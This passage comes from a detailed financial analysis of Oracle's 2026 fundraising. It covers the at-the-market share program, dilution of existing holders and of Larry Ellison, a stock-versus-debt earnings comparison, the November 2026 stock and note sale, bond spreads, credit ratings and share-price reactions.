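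Oracle did not need a new shareholder vote to create the shares, because its charter already allowed 11 billion. The forecast also left out stock promised to employees, who held 87.7 million restricted stock units at the end of November 2025. These units turn into shares if the employee stays long enough. Their number was almost three quarters of the number of shares Oracle expected to sell through the program.

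### The actual increase

Oracle had 3,023,726,695 shares on 31 August 2026, according to Ehsan (2026), in *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit*. That was 151 million, or 5.3%, more than the starting count in the February forecast. Some of the new shares went to employees rather than investors.

Oracle's share count rose by only 8 million between the end of November and 12 June, before any significant selling under the program, and those shares came from employee plans. It rose by another 143 million by the end of August, an increase that is harder to break down by source.

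The previous summer is a useful guide because Oracle was not selling stock to investors then. The share count rose by about 35 million between 31 May and 5 September 2025, based on the later figure in Oracle's *Form 10-Q Quarterly Report* (2025). Employees paid Oracle about $1.15 billion for stock that quarter, mostly to exercise options at an average price of around $50. Those purchases account for about 23 million of the new shares, and the other 12 million or so were probably restricted stock.

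In the summer of 2026 the employee programs brought in just $41 million, so employees exercised very few options. They also had fewer restricted awards left to vest, 81 million compared with 117 million a year earlier. They probably received 8 million to 12 million shares in total.

That leaves 131 million to 135 million shares sold through the ATM program, at an average price of about $150. The estimate based on Oracle's dividend payments was slightly more shares at a slightly lower price, but the difference is within that estimate's margin of error. The program added about 4.6% to the November 2025 share count, compared with 4.2% in the prospectus.

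### A holder of 1%

A holder of 1% of Oracle on 30 November 2025 had about 28.7 million shares. The table follows that holding, assuming the holder neither buys nor sells.

| Event | Shares added (millions) | Total shares (millions) | Holder's fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2025 | – | 2,872.6 | 1.000% |
| Employee stock to August 2026 | About 18 | About 2,891 | 0.994% |
| ATM program | About 133 | 3,023.7 | 0.950% |
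| November 2026 stock sale | 86.2 | 3,109.9 | 0.924% |
| Conversion of the preferred stock, January 2029 | 25.0 to 31.2 | 3,134.9 to 3,141.2 | 0.916% to 0.914% |

The holder's voting power falls by the same proportion, because each common share carries one vote. The preferred stock has almost no voting rights until it converts, so it doesn't dilute existing shareholders' votes before 2029.

The last line is too favorable, because it leaves out stock that employees receive after August 2026. Restricted stock alone has recently added about 50 million shares a year. If that continues until January 2029, the holder will own about 0.88%.

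During the ATM program, a shareholder could have kept the same fraction of Oracle by buying more stock. Someone with 1,000 shares would have needed about 46 more, costing roughly $6,900. Small investors could buy at about the price Oracle was getting. They could not count on doing so in November, when banks decided who received the discounted shares.

### Earnings per share: stock compared with debt

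Borrowing also lowers earnings per share, because interest reduces profit. The usual way to compare it with selling stock is to set the company's earnings yield (earnings per share divided by the share price) against the after-tax interest rate. If the earnings yield is lower, selling stock reduces earnings per share by less.

The comparison below is independent arithmetic from published figures, not an estimate by Oracle. It assumes that:

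- Oracle raises $20 billion entirely from stock or entirely from bonds, and the money earns nothing in the first year.
- Its other profit and its share count are the same as in fiscal 2026, when diluted earnings were $5.83 a share.
- Bonds cost the average coupon on the fixed-rate notes Oracle sold that month, and Oracle deducts the interest at the 21% US federal tax rate.
- Neither choice changes Oracle's share price or the interest on its other debt.

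| | February 2026 terms | November 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Share price | $164.58 | $116.00 |
| Earnings yield | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Average coupon | 5.82% | 7.77% |
| Interest rate after tax | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| Earnings per share after selling stock | $5.60 | $5.50 |
| Earnings per share after borrowing | $5.51 | $5.41 |

On February's terms, selling stock lowers earnings per share by $0.23, compared with $0.32 for borrowing. At the roughly $150 a share that Oracle actually received, earnings per share would be $5.57 after selling stock, still higher than after borrowing. By November both stock and debt had become more expensive, but stock kept its advantage because Oracle's borrowing costs had risen along with its earnings yield. Stock would have lost that advantage at a share price below about $127 at February's interest rates, or $95 at November's.

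The result depends on which earnings figure one uses. Oracle's adjusted earnings, which exclude stock pay and some other costs, were $7.63 a share for fiscal 2026. They give an earnings yield of 4.6% in February, level with the cost of debt, and 6.6% in November, when debt would have been cheaper. Both the $5.83 and the $7.63 include about $0.70 from the one-time sale of Oracle's stake in Ampere. Without that gain, stock was slightly cheaper than debt in February even on the adjusted figure.

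Profit growth makes selling stock more expensive for existing shareholders relative to borrowing, because interest on a fixed-rate bond stays the same while new shareholders own a fraction of every additional dollar of profit. When Oracle earns about $6.90 a share, stock sold at $150 lowers earnings per share by as much as borrowing at February's rates would have. Oracle earned $1.56 a share in the August quarter, or $6.24 at an annual rate, and in September it forecast adjusted earnings of $8.10 a share for fiscal 2027. If the data centers are as profitable as Oracle hopes, the new stock will soon lower earnings per share by more than debt would have.

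Higher earnings per share also don't prove that selling stock was the better choice. The comparison leaves out the obligation to repay $20 billion of bonds and the extra risk this debt creates for shareholders.

### What the published earnings show so far

In the August quarter, profit available to common shareholders rose 60% from a year earlier, but diluted earnings per share rose only 55% because there were more shares, including those issued to employees over the year.

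The quarter's earnings per share reflect only part of the ATM program's effect, because companies divide profit by the average number of shares over the period, and many of the new shares existed for only a few weeks of it. If all the shares outstanding on 31 August had existed throughout the quarter, diluted earnings would have been about $1.53 a share instead of $1.56.

As in fiscal 2026, Oracle left the preferred stock out of diluted earnings per share because counting it as converted would have raised the figure. In the August quarter, conversion would have saved $81 million in preferred dividends and added at most 31.2 million shares, raising diluted earnings per share from $1.56 to $1.57.

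The conversion in 2029 may increase earnings per share, because Oracle would no longer pay $325 million a year in preferred dividends. If Oracle's profit were the same as in fiscal 2026, diluted earnings would be $5.75 a share with a full year of preferred dividends and about $5.80 after conversion. Existing shareholders' ownership and votes would still fall by up to 1%.

### Larry Ellison's stake

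Ellison is by far the largest shareholder, so he bears more of any dilution than anyone else. In its annual report, Oracle valued the shares held by outsiders at $346.8 billion, based on the 28 November 2025 share price of about $202. That implies outsiders held about 1.72 billion shares. Directors, executives and other insiders held the remaining 1.16 billion, or 40% of the company, and nearly all of those were Ellison's.

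If Ellison and the other insiders kept the same number of shares, their stake fell to about 38% after the ATM program and 37% after the November sale. Converting the preferred stock will reduce it only slightly further.

Ellison very probably did not buy enough new shares to keep a 40% stake. To do so through the ATM program, he would have had to buy about 53 million shares for roughly $8 billion. US rules require executives to disclose purchases of their company's stock within two business days, so a purchase of that size would have been hard to miss. Oracle's results and announcements mention no purchase of new shares by him.

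Ellison had arranged to sell up to 50 million shares, worth about $7.5 billion, under a 10b5-1 plan, which lets an executive set the terms of future trades in advance to avoid trading on inside information. On 12 September 2026, Oracle (2026) announced that he had cancelled the plan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Larry Ellison has cancelled his plan to sell $7.5bn of Oracle stock* that Ellison cancelled it a day after it became public. He had sold no shares under it, according to Business Standard's *Larry Ellison cancels plan to sell Oracle stock* (2026).

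Ellison's sale would not have diluted anyone, because he would have been selling existing shares, and Oracle would have received no money. But it would have put another 50 million shares on the market soon after Oracle had sold 133 million. Oracle had reported that no director or officer adopted such a plan between March and May, so Ellison probably adopted this one in the summer, while Oracle was selling shares. Investors could reasonably have read the plan as a sign that he did not think $150 was far too low a price. The plan is only weak evidence of that, since it covered about 4% of his shares and people sell stock for many reasons.

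### Buybacks and stock pay

Before it sold new shares in 2026, Oracle had spent decades buying back its stock. At the end of November 2025 it held 5.54 billion of its own shares in treasury, nearly twice as many as investors owned. The at-the-market (ATM) program issued shares equal to only 2.4% of the treasury total.

Oracle made most of those buybacks when its stock was much cheaper. The shares traded below $80 as late as May 2021. If Oracle bought 133 million shares at $75 and later sold the same number at $150, it made about $10 billion before interest. Shareholders who held their stock throughout benefited, but Oracle borrowed to pay for many of the buybacks, which left it less room to borrow for data centers.

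By fiscal 2024 the buybacks had become small, and stock issued to employees was increasing the share count every year. The table covers the three fiscal years to May 2026 and includes the ATM program for comparison.

| | Change in shares (millions) | Cash received or paid by Oracle ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock issued to employees | +206 | +2.8 |
| Shares withheld to pay employees' taxes | -24 | -3.1 |
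| Buybacks | -15 | -1.9 |
| ATM program, summer 2026 | About +133 | +19.9 |

In fiscal 2026, employee plans added 73 million shares, or 2.6%. At that pace, the plans would dilute other shareholders as much in two years as the ATM program did in one summer. Oracle recorded a $4.8 billion expense for stock pay that year, based on the value of the awards when it granted them. The share price had risen since then, so the stock employees received was worth $17 billion more than they paid for it. Oracle issued these shares in exchange for employees' work and received very little cash for them.

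The row for taxes shows a less visible way Oracle turned to its shareholders for money. When restricted stock vests, the employee owes tax on it. The company can withhold some shares and pay the tax in cash, or deliver all the shares and let the employee sell some to pay it. Oracle spent $2.0 billion paying these taxes in fiscal 2024, $0.9 billion in fiscal 2025 and $0.1 billion in fiscal 2026. The change saved cash while Oracle was short of it, but more new shares reached the market. In fiscal 2024, withholding had kept 17 million shares out of the share count.

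### Whether shareholders lost or gained

Those who think shareholders lost can point to the sale price of around $150, only weeks after the stock had closed May at $225.78. On 2 November, analysts at the investment bank Stephens put their price target at $213. If the shares were worth that much in the summer, the formula above gives a loss of about $2.80 on each existing share, or 1.3% of its value. The total loss would be about $8 billion, of which Ellison would have borne more than $3 billion.

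The loss would also be permanent. Suppose Oracle's stock reaches $250 by January 2029. The shares it sold for $20 billion would then be worth about $33 billion, and the buyers would have gained $13 billion. Interest on $20 billion of bonds at February's rates would have cost about $2.2 billion after tax over the same period. Existing shareholders would have been far better off if Oracle had borrowed the money, as long as the extra debt had not caused it to lose its investment-grade rating or raised the interest on its other borrowing.

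One can also argue that the ATM program benefited existing shareholders, because the stock later fell. It closed at $119.22 on 2 November, about a fifth below the program's average sale price. If the shares were worth $119.22, the buyers overpaid, and existing shareholders gained about $1.35 per share. This judgment relies on hindsight, and news of the November sale had helped to lower the price. But an investor who says the summer price was too low has to explain why the market later valued the company at even less.

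Selling stock also spread some of the risk of the data centers to new shareholders. If Oracle spends the $20 billion on equipment that turns out to be worth $15 billion, the new shareholders bear about 4% of the loss. If Oracle had borrowed the money instead, existing shareholders would bear the whole loss, and the company would still owe the full $20 billion. Existing shareholders also benefited from a safer credit rating and perhaps from lower spreads on the February bonds, though the lower spreads saved only about $75 million a year.

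Dilution cannot explain most of shareholders' losses in 2026. Oracle's market value fell by about $52 billion after the June funding plan. The ATM program could have transferred that much to new investors only if each new share had been worth about $400 more than its buyer paid. Between 30 January and 2 November, the value of Oracle's common stock fell from about $473 billion to $361 billion, even though investors put in $20 billion of new money. The main cause must have been lower expectations for Oracle's business, spending and customers.

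The ATM program probably cost existing shareholders little or no value, because Oracle sold at market prices and the stock later fell. The November sale is easier to fault because its $116 price was below the previous Friday's close. Measured against that close, the sale transferred about $1.2 billion from existing shareholders to the buyers, or about $0.41 per existing share.

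## The November 2026 raise and the promise of no more bonds

On 2 November 2026, Oracle sold $10 billion of common stock and $10 billion of notes. Investors had known since June that it wanted to raise about that much more. But Oracle had told them three times since February that it did not expect to issue any more bonds that year.

### What Oracle had said about borrowing

| Date in 2026 | What Oracle told investors or did |
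|---|---|
| 1 February | Planned a "single, one-time issuance" of bonds and expected no more in calendar 2026 |
| 10 March | Repeated that it expected no more bonds in calendar 2026 |
| 10 June | Expected no additional debt in calendar 2026 |
| 10 September | Published quarterly results without repeating the forecast |
| 28 October | Set a limit on new funding that allowed for $10 billion of debt |
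| 2 November | Sold $10 billion of notes |

Oracle never promised not to borrow. Each time, it stated an expectation and added a legal notice that its forecasts might prove wrong. In February, it listed the risk that new business could make it reconsider how much money it needed. It came closest to a promise in March, when Oracle (2026) referred in the legal notice to "our intention not to issue additional bonds in calendar year 2026". US securities law generally protects a company from lawsuits over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company identified it as a forecast and warned of the main risks.

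In June, Oracle (2026) widened the forecast from bonds to debt of any kind, which would include bank loans. In the same paragraph, it said it planned to raise about $40 billion in fiscal 2027. The ATM program accounted for half of that, so Oracle still had $20 billion to raise by the end of May 2027, and RTTNews reported the plan that way the next morning. To keep to both statements, Oracle could sell stock at any time but would have to wait until January to borrow.

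The amount Oracle raised in November was therefore no surprise, but the timing and form were. Oracle borrowed at least two months earlier than it had forecast. It also sold the new stock all at once and at a discount, after spending the summer selling shares gradually at market prices.

In its September results, Oracle (2026) reported that it had completed the ATM program and that its newest AI contracts did not change its plans to raise capital, but it left out its earlier forecast about debt. The omission may have been a hint, but companies often stop repeating old forecasts without meaning anything by it, and Oracle did not withdraw this one.

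The forecast had helped Oracle's bonds rally in February. The final figure for the year was $35 billion, more than Oracle had led bondholders to expect but less than the $40 billion to $60 billion some had feared.

### The October cap

Oracle changed its position on 28 October, at an investor meeting in Las Vegas. It limited new money from the capital markets to $20 billion from fiscal 2027 through fiscal 2030, which ends in May 2030. Oracle expected half to be equity and half debt. The $20 billion it had already raised through the ATM program did not count toward the limit.

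Hilary Maxson, the chief financial officer, described the $20 billion as "the final amount needed" to complete the current round of investment, and said she had already told investors that Oracle would need up to that much by May 2027 (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*). This explains the amount but not why Oracle no longer planned to wait until 2027 to borrow.

The cap excludes refinancing. When $3.5 billion of the February notes come due in February 2029, Oracle can sell the same amount of new notes to repay them without counting them toward the cap. Oracle will therefore very probably sell more bonds before 2030, even if it respects the cap.

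The cap also excludes financing from outside the capital markets. Oracle can still sign leases, take prepayments from customers and use vendor financing, in which a supplier lets it pay for equipment over time. Ehsan noted that these arrangements reduce the cash Oracle needs upfront but make it more dependent on a few large AI customers.

Along with the cap, Oracle forecast that capital expenditure would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and that free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Analysts had generally expected free cash flow to still be negative in fiscal 2029, according to a Chinese news report, 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026). Maxson said Oracle would fund its own growth from that year on. Oracle (2026) forecast revenue of at least $225 billion for fiscal 2030, more than three times the $67.4 billion of fiscal 2026.

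Oracle published its forecasts at 2:21 p.m. in New York. Its shares had been near $130 until 2:20 p.m. and then jumped 13% within minutes, as Prior (2026) reported in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Adds $40 Billion In Market Value*. They closed at $144.54, up 10.7%.

### The sale on 2 November

Oracle used the entire allowance on the third trading day after announcing it. It filed to sell the stock and the notes on the morning of Monday 2 November and announced the prices that evening. Ehsan reported that the filing came 23 minutes after analysts at Stephens advised clients to buy Oracle's shares.

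Oracle sold 86,206,897 shares at $116 each, raising $10 billion. EconoTimes reported that Oracle expected to keep about $9.9 billion after fees and costs. The sale cost about 1% of the money raised, roughly twice the ATM program's rate, not counting the discount to the market price, but Oracle knew that evening how much it would get.

The stock and note sales could each go ahead without the other, so investors ordering the notes had no guarantee that $10 billion of new equity would rank below them. Both sales were due to close on 4 November.

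As in February, Oracle said it would use the money for general corporate purposes, according to Reuters' *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026). Ehsan found nothing in the filings that tied the money to a particular data center or customer.

Oracle also agreed not to sell more stock for 60 days, with some exceptions. Counted from 2 November, this lock-up lasts until about 1 January 2027. Banks usually ask for one so that the company doesn't compete with the investors who have just bought its shares. The lock-up is binding, whereas the cap, which runs more than three years longer, is a policy that Oracle announced to investors and could change.

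### How much more the notes cost than in February

The November notes pay much higher interest than those Oracle sold in February. The table compares each November series with the February series closest in maturity. Spreads and changes are in basis points. The changes in Treasury yields are estimates, because the Treasury yields were calculated by subtracting the spread from the notes' yield in February and from their coupon in November.

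| Due | Amount ($ billion) | Coupon | Spread in February | Spread in November | Rise in spread | Rise in Treasury yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2.0 | 7.000% | 95 | 240 | 145 | About 95 |
| 2031 | 1.75 | 7.450% | 115 | 275 | 160 | About 85 |
| 2033 | 2.25 | 7.850% | 130 | 305 | 175 | About 75 |
| 2037 (2036 in February) | 2.5 | 8.000% | 145 | 310 | 165 | About 60 |
| 2046 | 1.5 | 8.650% | 170 | 335 | 165 | About 45 |

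In February, Oracle's ten-year notes yielded 5.729%, a Treasury yield of 4.279% plus a spread of 1.45 percentage points. In November, the coupon was 8.000% and the spread was 3.10 points, which implies a Treasury yield of about 4.90%. Oracle's borrowing cost rose by about 2.3 points. About 0.6 points came from higher Treasury yields, which affect every borrower, and the other 1.65 points were extra compensation for lending to Oracle.

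The wider spread accounts for about 60% of the increase on the three-year notes and nearly 80% on the 20-year notes. The share differs mainly because yields on short-term Treasury bonds had risen more than those on long-term ones.

The five series cost Oracle about $777 million a year in interest, compared with about $539 million at the February coupons for the same maturities. Wider spreads account for about $162 million of the difference, and higher Treasury yields for nearly all the rest. Oracle's interest expense had already risen 55% in a year, to $1.4 billion in the August quarter, according to Moadel (2026), in *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding*. The new notes add $194 million a quarter.

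The whole increase in spreads can't be attributed to Oracle's own finances, because other large companies were also selling bonds to pay for data centers, and investors may have wanted more yield from all of them. The comparison also covers only two days, nine months apart. The June funding plan, a downgrade and a steep fall in the share price all came between those days, and the two sets of spreads can't show how much each contributed.

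Investors who bought in February have lost money on paper. If the notes due in 2036 yielded 8%, like the new ten-year notes, they would be worth about $85 for each $100 of face value, compared with the $99.78 buyers paid. Those who hold the notes until 2036 will still get the full $100 unless Oracle defaults.

Oracle borrowed for shorter periods in November than in February. In February, 31% of the debt it sold was due in 2056 or 2066, but in November it sold nothing longer than 20 years, and 60% of the notes fall due by 2033. One likely reason is that Oracle did not want to pay such high rates for 30 or 40 years. Another is that fewer investors may have been willing to lend to it for that long. The drawback is that more debt falls due soon, including $5.5 billion from the two sales that Oracle must repay or refinance in 2029, on top of any older debt due that year.

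### The S&P downgrade and the November ratings

S&P had cut Oracle's rating in July from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk, mainly because Oracle's spending plans had grown and its cash deficit had grown with them. Oracle's stock sales had lowered S&P's forecast of its leverage, but the forecast was still above 4, the most S&P would accept for a BBB rating.

| Agency | Rating and outlook in February | Rating and outlook in November |
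|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Baa2, negative | Baa2, negative |
| S&P | BBB, negative | BBB-, stable |
| Fitch | BBB, stable | BBB, stable |

None of the three agencies lowered its rating because of the November sale. S&P's outlook was now stable, meaning it did not expect to cut the rating again soon. Moody's still had a negative outlook, and a one-step cut would bring its rating level with S&P's.

Fitch affirmed Oracle's rating and said it did not expect the company to "raise material incremental capital over the rating horizon", the period Fitch's forecasts cover. Fitch is therefore assuming that Oracle will keep to its cap. If Oracle raised a large amount of new money before 2030, it would undermine part of the case for the rating and its credibility with investors.

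If only S&P downgraded Oracle to junk, some investment-grade funds could still hold its bonds. Bloomberg's main US index, for example, uses the middle of the three agencies' ratings, which in November was still BBB or its equivalent. But some investors and loan agreements use the lowest rating, and S&P already rates Oracle just one notch above junk.

The downgrade explains only part of the increase in Oracle's spreads. A one-step downgrade within investment grade usually widens a company's spread by tens of basis points, but Oracle's widened by about 165. In February, lenders were already charging Oracle more than is usual for its rating, and by November that gap was much larger.

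### The share price

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Change | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | About $130.50 | – | Last close before the cap |
| 28 October | $144.54 | +10.7% | Cap and cash flow forecasts |
| 29 October | About $139.55 | -3.5% | – |
| 30 October | $130.67 | -6.4% | Last close before the sale |
| 2 November | $119.22 | -8.8% | Stock and notes sold |
| 3 November, morning | $125.81 | +5.5% | Final terms known |

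Oracle's shares fell 17.5% between 28 October and 2 November, but more than half of the drop came before Oracle filed to sell anything. By Friday 30 October, the shares were back to their price before the investor meeting. Some investors may have guessed that a sale was close, since Oracle had just told them how much it would raise. Others may have become less confident in forecasts that depend on spending and revenue two or three years away.

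Oracle's shares fell $11.45 on 2 November, taking about $35 billion off its market value. Selling 86 million shares below Friday's price directly cost existing shareholders only about $0.41 a share. Most of the drop must therefore reflect what investors inferred from the sale, or other news that day.

The common shares recovered more than half of the loss the next morning, and the price of the preferred stock suggests that they kept most of this recovery over the following days. The preferred stock, which tends to move in the same direction as the common stock, closed at $40.23 on 13 November, about 2% below its price at the end of October. The common stock was therefore probably still slightly below $130.67 in the middle of the month.

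### Settled funding or a sign of urgency

Supporters of the sale thought it settled how Oracle would pay for its data centers. Rob Oliver, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, said the sale "seems to be exactly what they previewed" and was puzzled by the market's reaction. Oracle also raised the full amount at once, which ended uncertainty about when the next sale would come. That uncertainty had weighed on the shares during the ATM program. The analyst Anurag Rana had already said after the October meeting that the plan should ease concern about how long Oracle's heavy spending would last.

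Critics could reasonably ask why Oracle didn't wait for better terms, given that it expects $30 billion of free cash flow in fiscal 2029. It accepted $116 a share when the stock was trading at about 14 times expected earnings, compared with a five-year average of 21, and it agreed to pay about 8% a year for ten-year financing.

By a rough calculation, Oracle needed new money by the spring, but not as early as November. It held $36.4 billion of cash at the end of August and had about $52 billion of net cash capital expenditure left for the fiscal year, excluding equipment that customers pay for in advance. If its operations brought in $12 billion a quarter without prepayments, as they did over the summer, and dividends cost $1.6 billion a quarter, it would have spent about $21 billion more than it received over the nine months to the end of May. That would have left about $15 billion before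 any debt repayments, which is little cash for a company of Oracle's size.

There were still good reasons to sell early. Oracle's quarter was due to end on 30 November, and it would soon know results that investors didn't. So if it hadn't sold in early November, it might have had to wait until after its December results, close to the holidays. Other companies were also competing for the same investors' money, and Meta had announced a stock sale several times as large only days before. If AI stocks had fallen further over the winter, Oracle might have had to accept even worse terms while holding less cash.

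Oracle probably acted out of caution rather than because it was running out of money. It paid a high price to avoid the risk of being unable to raise the money later, and that price shows that investors took the risk seriously too. But the decision also means that Oracle's managers were not confident enough in their forecasts, or in the market's response to them, to wait two months.

The sale did not end the doubts. On 20 November, Oracle said in a statement that it had all the money it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract and was the first hyperscaler "fully funded for this investment cycle". It called the November sale its "final capital raise". In *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*, Scott (2026) described the contract's financing as among the most closely scrutinized.

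In the same statement, Oracle described any further private talks with vendors as additional options and said its ability to deliver on the OpenAI contract did not depend on them. It rejected in advance any media reports to the contrary. Since the cap does not cover vendor financing, Oracle could take on more obligations to its suppliers and still say it had kept its promise. The statement did not address Oracle's earlier forecast about debt in 2026, and it included the same kind of cautionary legal language as the forecasts in February, March and June.

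### The total for 2026

The table shows how much Oracle raised in calendar 2026, in billions of dollars and before fees.

| | February | June–August | November | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior notes | 25 | – | 10 | 35 |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | 5 | – | – | 5 |
| Common stock | – | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 20 | 70 |

Oracle kept to the even split between debt and equity that it had announced in February, but it raised $70 billion instead of $45 billion to $50 billion. Fees and other costs took roughly $240 million of the $35 billion raised in equity. The lock-up makes another stock sale before the end of the year unlikely.

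The split looks less even over a longer period. In fiscal 2026, which included the September 2025 bonds, Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and only $5 billion of equity. In the first half of fiscal 2027, it raised $10 billion of debt and $30 billion of equity, matching the $40 billion total it had announced in June. From September 2025 to November 2026, Oracle raised $53 billion from bonds and $35 billion from stock, so debt made up about 60% of the total.
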